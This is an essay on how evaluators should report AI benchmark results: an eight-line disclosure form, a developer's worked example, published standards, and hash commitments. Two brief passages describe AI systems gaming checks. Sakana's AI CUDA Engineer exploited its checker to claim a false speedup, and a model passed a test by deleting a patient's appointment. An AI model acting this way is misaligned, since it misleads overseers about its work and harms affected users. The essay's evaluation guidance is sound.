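| Line | What the evaluator states | Errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Items | How she chose them, and whether an earlier model's failures played a part | Regression to the mean, or a test built around one model's weak spots |
| 2. Attempts | How many tries each model got at each item, and who or what picked the best one | Unequal attempt budgets, or a choice made with the answer key |
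| 3. Checker | What decided success, and what share of wrong answers it accepted | False successes, above all when true ability is low |
| 4. Older models | Their scores when she reran them with the same items, prompt, tools and time | A jump that comes from a new setup or from skipped releases |
| 5. Counts | Successes and distinct items as whole numbers, with an exact 95% interval | False precision, or many attempts at a few items passed off as many items |
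| 6. Not shown | Other tests, models and runs that she tried and left out | Selection of the best result |
| 7. Claim | Whether she claims that a model did something once, how often it succeeds, or a step change, and for which tasks | A claim that grows as people repeat it |
| 8. Evidence | Which items and transcripts she has released, and what she committed to before the test | Changes made after seeing the results, and mistakes that only an outsider would notice |

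An evaluator who can't fill in a line should write "not measured", because readers could easily take a missing line to mean there was nothing to report. For the same reason, the academic review discussed below recommends that benchmark builders explain why they skip any item on its checklist.

A report should state how many attempts the model was given, because this can account for most of a score. According to Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the same model's score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72. If DeepMind had changed methods between two models instead, a reader who didn't know about the change would have seen a nearly fivefold jump.

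Following line 5 would have made the reported result for Claude Mythos Preview clearer. "181 of 250 attempts, on four distinct flaws" is barely longer than "181 exploits", and readers can see from it that most of the successes were repeats.

### The developer's form

In her original post, the developer said that the new model solves 75% of her jobs, up from 8%, and called this a step change. Suppose she now fills in the form. To do this, she has to read the solutions her tests accepted and run the three models released between the old one and the new one.

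| Line | Her entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Items | Twelve past jobs that I saved before any of these models came out. Most took me an afternoon. No model's failures affected the choice. |
| 2. Attempts | One per job for every model. I restarted one job because my own server crashed. |
| 3. Checker | My existing automated tests. I also read every solution they accepted. One of the new model's nine was wrong: it fixed a double booking by deleting the second patient's appointment. |
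| 4. Older models | Same prompt, tools and thirty minutes. In order of release, the four older models solved 1, 3, 5 and 7 jobs. |
| 5. Counts | New model: 8 of 12 (35% to 90%). The one before it: 7 of 12 (28% to 85%). |
| 6. Not shown | I also had the two newest models write appointment reminders and saw no difference. |
| 7. Claim | A comparison on maintenance jobs in my own code. I don't claim a step change. |
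| 8. Evidence | The code belongs to a client, so I can't release it. I've published two rewritten jobs, and I committed to the full set before the newest model came out. |

Her headline becomes "The new model solved 8 of my 12 old maintenance jobs, one more than the model before it."

Most of the change comes from line 4. The new model lost only one job because of the wrong solution, but after the reruns the scores no longer supported a claim of a step change. Scores had risen by two jobs with each earlier release, and they rose by one with the newest. If the newest model also solved the seven jobs that its predecessor solved, the two models differ on only one job, and that is no evidence that either is better. The new model is still clearly better than the oldest one. If it also solved the one job that the oldest model solved, the paired p-value is 0.016.

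If the three models in between had solved almost none of the jobs, the same form would have supported her original claim. She would only have needed to add that the jobs were about equally hard.

Her entry for the checker also shows why a small evaluation should rely more on reading solutions and less on estimating error rates. Her tests accepted one of the new model's four wrong answers, so the exact interval for the false-accept rate runs from 0.6% to 81%. That estimate is nearly useless, but she doesn't need it because she read every accepted solution and corrected the count. Someone with a thousand items can't do that, and has to read a sample and report the false-accept rate.

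### What existing standards require

Several groups have published reporting standards for larger or more formal evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and used it to audit ten agent benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues for the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail".

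| Standard | Where it applies | What the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, version 1, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks in companies' model reports | 28 criteria, including the number of items, a sample item, how an automatic grader compared with people, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist, 2025 | Benchmarks for AI agents | Among other things, the benchmark's known limitations, what its builders did about them, and how to interpret the results |
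| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmark tests of language models and agents | Statistical uncertainty, results for each item, and claims with suitable qualifications |
| Ganhotra's audit trail, November 2026 | Coding leaderboards and companies' internal benchmarks | What human reviewers checked and removed, requirements that the tasks don't mention, checks for leaked answers, the remaining uncertainty, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test |

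All four are voluntary, and Ganhotra's is one researcher's proposal.

STREAM is the most detailed. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society to develop it. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it meets only minimally. For the number of items, the minimum is to state how many questions the model answered. If the company used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the test's original length and how the company chose that part.

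Some of STREAM's criteria go beyond the eight lines. A company should state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it wrote this down before the test. It should also predict how models will perform in the near future. Both would help with claims about a step change, because an evaluator who writes down in advance what ordinary progress would look like can't change that standard after seeing the results. STREAM's checklist has no separate criterion for rerunning older models in the same setup, a step that matters more for a claim about a jump than for a claim about danger.

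The NIST draft also encourages evaluators to release transcripts, which it calls an emerging practice. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports this and also argues that a single run should never serve as proof of reliability. The researchers had tested 14 models with five runs per task, and they point out that two models with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. If the new model fails the same four of the dental developer's twelve jobs every time, she can do those four herself, but if the four change from run to run, she has to check all twelve.

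Two related documents come closer to official rules, but neither provides the guidance that small tests lack. One is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It builds on the NIST draft and tells evaluators to compare automated scoring with human judgments on a representative sample. It also tells them to record each change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect on the results. But it explicitly leaves out how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results, the two things the dental developer most needs help with.

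The nearest thing to a binding rule is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a footnote in the same guidance mentions. It requires evidence that an evaluation's results are reproducible, reflect the model rather than a flaw in the test, and hold outside the test. Companies choose whether to sign the code, and this part covers the most capable models, so it doesn't apply to a developer who posts results from her own tasks.

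NIST is still adding to its guidance. It opened a draft on uplift for comment on 24 November, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it.

### How much do researchers and laboratories report?

Even peer-reviewed papers often leave out basic statistics. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced a relevant language-model benchmark. Only 16% of those used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

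The choice of items was often weak. About 12% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to get, and another 27% used some. Bean and colleagues give the example of problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

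These percentages are approximate because the experts had to make judgments, and agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it can't show how often laboratories report uncertainty on their own tests. They probably do so no more often than academics whose papers had to pass review.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Of the 23 criteria it counts, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and the other seven by none. No company gave a sample question, fully described how it had prompted and equipped the model, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

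For one virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the scores for human experts that OpenAI and Anthropic gave. No single test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, even partly. The highest count for a single test was 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4.

The virology test shows that the answer format can also hide progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to find every correct answer, which is harder. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The single-answer version had probably become too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI's report named the format, but a reader would have needed to know that a harder one existed to recognize the problem.

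This comparison doesn't test whether companies follow STREAM, because all three reports came out before STREAM was published. Reed and colleagues helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, and they had the impression that reporting was improving.

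Ganhotra gives examples of weaker reporting from 2026. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't tell if the 4.6-point gain is more than noise. If the two scores came from separate samples, each would need at least about 750 tasks for the 95% interval for the gain to exclude zero. A paired comparison on the same tasks might need fewer. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 included an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor.

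Companies sometimes disclose more about other people's benchmarks. OpenAI noted beside GPT-5.5's score on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Pro that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra objects that companies keep reporting such scores anyway, and that OpenAI published the conclusions of its benchmark audits without saying which tasks were faulty. With that list, other people could have rescored their models on the sound tasks.

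### Committing to evidence that nobody else can see

An evaluator who can't publish her evidence yet can publish a hash of it, which is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from the file. When she later releases the file, anyone can run it through the same function. If the result matches the published string, she had the file when she published the hash and hasn't changed it since.

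With a good hash function, nobody can practically work back from the string to the file, so publishing the string reveals nothing. The evaluator also can't swap in a better file later, because it is practically impossible to construct two different files with the same string.

Carlini and colleagues did this in April 2026 for undisclosed flaws and exploits that Claude Mythos Preview had found. They listed 15 56-character strings for items such as attacks on web browsers and a way around a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each string with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

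Until then, the strings prove very little. Carlini and colleagues themselves pointed out that the files could be empty. A hash can't show that an exploit works, that the model wrote it without help, or how many attempts failed. The 15 strings also don't support Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of other serious flaws. The strings are useful because Anthropic would look bad later if the files turned out to be worthless.

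A dishonest evaluator could also cheat by committing to every possible score. Before a test with twelve jobs, she could write 13 documents, each predicting a different score from 0 to 12, and publish their strings in different places. After the test, she would reveal only the correct prediction. Readers can guard against this by trusting a commitment only if the evaluator listed all her strings in one place and revealed the document behind each one.

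If the developer committed to a short file, such as one that said only "8 of 12", a reader could hash all 13 possible scores and find the match in seconds. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this.

For a small test, it is most useful to commit to the items, the checker and the scoring rule before the new model comes out. The developer can then show that she didn't drop a job the model failed or loosen her tests after seeing the results. She should post the string somewhere with a date she can't alter. This takes a few minutes, and she never has to make the client's code public. If someone disputes her result, she can show the files to one person both sides trust.

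### Do such rules change results?

McCaslin and colleagues cite medicine as a field that reporting standards have improved. The best-known evidence for this comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), which covers large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, after public registration had become the norm, only 2 (8%) did. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 6,000.

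When researchers register a trial, they name its main outcome in advance, so they can't choose a more flattering one later. A useless treatment has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on any one outcome. If researchers can choose among ten unrelated outcomes after seeing the results, the chance of finding at least one such benefit is 22%. A developer who runs ten small tests and posts the best result likewise has more chances of getting a flattering one by luck.

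Kaplan and Irvin's comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall. Nobody randomly assigned trials to register, and ordinary heart care improved at about the same time, so new treatments had to beat a higher standard. Researchers may also have tested the most promising treatments first. The 55 trials were large and publicly funded, so smaller or commercial trials might show a different pattern.

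The evidence supports the lines of the form that require stating the test in advance and disclosing the results left out. It offers little information on whether reporting a confidence interval or a false-accept rate changes anyone's conclusions. AI models do improve from one release to the next, so honest reporting would probably shrink many claimed jumps without turning most of them into null results.

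### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Most lines of the form take a minute each, because the evaluator already knows the answers, though someone who posts about a new model for fun may still reasonably object to filling it in. The dental developer would spend the most time on the checker and the older models. Reading nine solutions at twenty minutes each takes three hours, and running three more models takes an afternoon at most, so the full form takes her about a day.

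The statistics are the easy part. Chandrahas designed his free software library to install in under five minutes and work from a table with one row per item and model. With twelve items or fewer, its permutation test checks every possible pattern of results (4,096 for twelve items), so it doesn't depend on large-sample formulas. The library also gives a bootstrap interval with each comparison, but she should ignore that interval for an evaluation this small.

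The length of the report should depend on what the evaluator claims, because a day's work is too much for a casual post but very little for a claim that might lead a company to reorganise its staff. For an existence claim, one sentence is enough if it gives the task, the number of attempts and who or what checked the result: "It fixed the double-booking bug on the second try, and I read the code." If the evaluator gives a success rate or compares two models, and other people might choose a model because of it, they need all eight lines.

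A company that announces a step change to customers, investors or officials should also publish a forecast from earlier models, with a range, before it runs the new model. It should release the result for every item and have someone outside the company repeat at least part of the test on new items. If the claim concerns a dangerous ability, STREAM is a better template than the eight lines.

The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, because some evidence would help attackers and some test items would become useless once a model had trained on them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company omit sensitive details from its report, share them with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. Reed and colleagues add that publishing a single sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out, carries little risk of contaminating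 a test. Both remedies work only if the company discloses that it has redacted material, as METR did in its assessment of Anthropic.

Commercial secrecy deserves less sympathy. Stating that a test had 80 items and one attempt per item gives a competitor almost nothing.

People can also fill in a form without thinking, or learn to write entries that sound good. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as whether a report describes how the company developed its test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. They acknowledge that a report can meet their standard, STREAM, even if the evaluation is badly flawed, because STREAM covers only reporting.

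Disclosure doesn't prevent every false claim, but it can help outsiders find errors. Sakana could have filled in all eight lines honestly and still announced a false speedup for its AI CUDA Engineer, because it didn't know that the system had exploited the checker. But Sakana had published the kernels, so an outsider could find the problem. People outside OpenAI couldn't check its internal coding benchmark in the same way.

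Most people will never read the form, so the most important limits have to be in the sentence that people will copy. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it. An audit trail on another page wouldn't have stopped him. Including the limits need not reduce press coverage much, since in the study of health news, press releases with caveats got at least as much coverage as those without. A journalist who reads only the developer's new headline will still learn that the developer tested the models on twelve jobs and that the new model solved one more than its predecessor.
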